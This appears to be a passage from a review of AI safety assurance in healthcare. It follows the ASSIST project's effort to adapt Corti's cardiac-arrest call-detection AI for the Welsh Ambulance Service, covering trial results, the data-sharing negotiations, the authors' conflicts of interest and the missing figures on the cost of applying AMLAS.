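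According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the Copenhagen system uses a neural network to turn the sound of the call into text, and a classifier then predicts from the text whether the patient is in cardiac arrest. The developers trained the system on unedited recordings of calls to the emergency number 112. The system does not explain its predictions. In the version planned for Wales, the AI would also guide the call handler's questions and record important cues, but the call handler would make the final decision.

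The first results were promising. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* describes an analysis of 108,607 past calls from Copenhagen. In *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues (2022) report that the AI recognised significantly more cardiac arrests than the human operators, but its specificity was slightly lower, so it raised more false alarms.

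Even a slight loss of specificity matters because cardiac arrests are rare. *To explain or not to explain?* reports that they make up less than 1% of Copenhagen's emergency calls. In 10,000 calls there would be at most 100 arrests, and dispatchers would miss about 25 of them. If specificity fell by one percentage point, the AI would raise about 99 more false alarms, roughly four for every missed arrest it could catch.

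A randomised trial in Denmark then tested the AI with working dispatchers. The AI again recognised arrests better than the dispatchers did, but those who received its alerts did not perform significantly better than those without them. The trial did not investigate why. Some alerts may have arrived after the dispatcher had recognised the arrest, or dispatchers may have doubted them. The result strongly supports Preston and colleagues' main argument, because a safety case based on the model's accuracy would have led people to expect a benefit that did not appear.

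### From Copenhagen to Wales

The Welsh Ambulance Service covers about three million people and handles more than half a million calls a year. Corti's earlier evaluations took place in densely populated cities, whereas much of Wales is rural and ambulances travel further. Callers speak Welsh English or Welsh. Sujan and colleagues expected too few cardiac-arrest calls in Welsh to train the AI easily, and wanted the safety case to show that the AI could handle those calls anyway. In AMLAS terms, these are questions about the relevance and completeness of the data.

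The ASSIST project began in December 2020, according to LifeStories Magazine (2022). The team planned to interview 15 to 20 members of the ambulance service, analyse the hazards, turn them into requirements for the AI, and test it in a simulated call centre. The tests would measure call handlers' workload and how quickly they recognised a cardiac arrest and acted. The planned safety case followed the NHS standards for health IT. The planned steps resemble those of AMLAS, but the published plan does not mention the method, so ASSIST is better evidence about the conditions for using AMLAS than about AMLAS itself.

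The team completed the interviews and used them with SEIPS, a model of healthcare work that covers people, tasks, tools, the organisation, and the physical and external environment. The University of York's *ASsuring Safe artificial Intelligence in ambulance Service 999 Triaging (ASSIST)* reports that the interviews helped define the operational design domain and the safety requirements for the clinical system. Preston and colleagues add that the team drew up a "people map" of everyone involved and made recommendations for using the AI.

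Neither account includes what the call handlers said in the interviews, which were to cover changes to their work, training, their confidence in the AI and how to investigate incidents. Their answers could have helped to explain the Danish trial. For example, if call handlers would finish their usual questions before acting on an alert, an earlier alert would save little time. Without published findings, ASSIST shows that a team can study the work system, but it does not show what the study contributed to safety.

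### Eighteen months of talks about data

Corti needed recordings of Welsh emergency calls to adapt and test the AI. The ambulance service already recorded and audited its calls, but it could not simply share the recordings. The team describes why in *Information governance as a socio-technical process* (Rees, Holding and Sujan, 2023).

The original agreements assumed that the recordings would be anonymous, but this was impossible because a voice can reveal a person's age, sex, origins and health even without a name. Asking callers for consent would have meant contacting them about what may have been the worst moment of their lives. The law lets health staff assume consent when they use information to treat a patient, but testing an AI for safety does not count as treatment.

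Regulators and advisers agreed that the project did not fit the existing rules, but gave the team no formal advice. The negotiations lasted more than 18 months. English and Welsh law also allows the use of identifiable health data without consent in special cases, after review by an advisory group. Rees and colleagues describe this route but do not report an application. The University of York's *More than research* says the project found that the existing mechanisms were not enough for practical deployment.

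There were technical and organisational obstacles as well:

- The ambulance service had to assess the privacy risks, but its staff lacked the technical knowledge to complete the form without Corti. The partners had to sign confidentiality agreements before they could discuss the details.
- Informal advice favoured running the AI on the ambulance service's own computers, so that the recordings would not leave. Corti doubted whether a local copy was feasible outside its usual development system.
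- Neither Corti nor the ambulance service had experience of structured safety assurance. They relied on outside safety and human-factors experts, who in turn needed access to both organisations' data.

Running the AI locally could also have shifted responsibility for its safety from Corti to the ambulance service, which was less able to take it on. Rees and colleagues recommend starting this work early and training both developers and health organisations in safety assurance. The practical lesson for teams using AMLAS is to settle the legal basis for the data during scoping, because the method's data requirements are of little use if nobody can lawfully collect the data.

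York reports that the Welsh Ambulance Service has not yet deployed the AI, and describes this as part of the project's success. Corti, however, announced the project under the title *The NHS implements artificial intelligence to support emergency calls in Wales*. Rees says the project gave the service "the keys to unlock the potential for future AI". It is reasonable to count the legal lessons as a result, but the project's page reports only that work on the safety case had started, so the project's original question, whether the AI would be safe in Wales, remains unanswered.

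### Who gave these opinions

Almost all these accounts come from people with a stake in the methods. Ibrahim Habli co-wrote AMLAS, SACE, the NHS appraisal, the 22-project review and the plan for ASSIST. Mark Sujan worked on ASSIST and then co-wrote the review that singled it out. Three people who co-wrote the ASSIST plan worked for Corti. John McDermid of York, who co-wrote SACE, was the journal editor who handled the paper on data sharing.

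The authors disclose these connections, which affect how much weight each finding deserves but do not make the findings wrong. A project team has little reason to exaggerate its own failure to obtain data, so the account of the 18 months is credible. The appraisal's conclusion that AMLAS is appropriate for healthcare deserves less weight, because York staff and employees of both companies helped write the appraisal.

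The choice of companies also affects the findings, because both had products in use or nearly ready and were willing to discuss safety with the NHS. A small start-up with no one responsible for quality or regulation would probably find AMLAS more burdensome. Kheiron also limited what it told the researchers about trade-offs in order to protect its intellectual property, even though some of its staff helped write the paper.

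Few outsiders other than SMIRK's developers and Barker and colleagues have given opinions. Rajiv Murali of the defence company Thales spoke about naval camera systems at the UDT conference in April 2026. His talk, *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications*, covered aligning their assurance with AMLAS and tightening the requirements as people supervise the system less closely. The talk is a sign of industry interest, but the conference programme gives no results.

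### The missing figures on cost

Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that producing a safety argument takes considerable effort, but nobody in these accounts measured it. Borg and colleagues count 34 documents in a full application of AMLAS, but documents can vary greatly in length. The only duration any team reports for a particular obstacle is the 18 months of negotiations in ASSIST, which is elapsed time rather than hours worked.

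The amount of work also depends on what a company already has. Both manufacturers in the NHS appraisal were already producing much of the scoping-stage content for their regulators, though not always as separate documents. The SAFR project's literature review found that the main risk-management standards in healthcare overlap considerably, so one piece of evidence could serve several of them. A company in this position might need to add only the missing links between hazards, requirements and data. A company that starts with only a trained model would have to reconstruct its reasons for decisions made months earlier.

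A manufacturer could provide much better figures by recording the hours its engineers, clinicians and safety specialists spend on each AMLAS document. It should also note which documents led to a change in the product. For example, if the data requirements revealed a missing group of patients and the development log changed nothing, the company would know to shorten the log.
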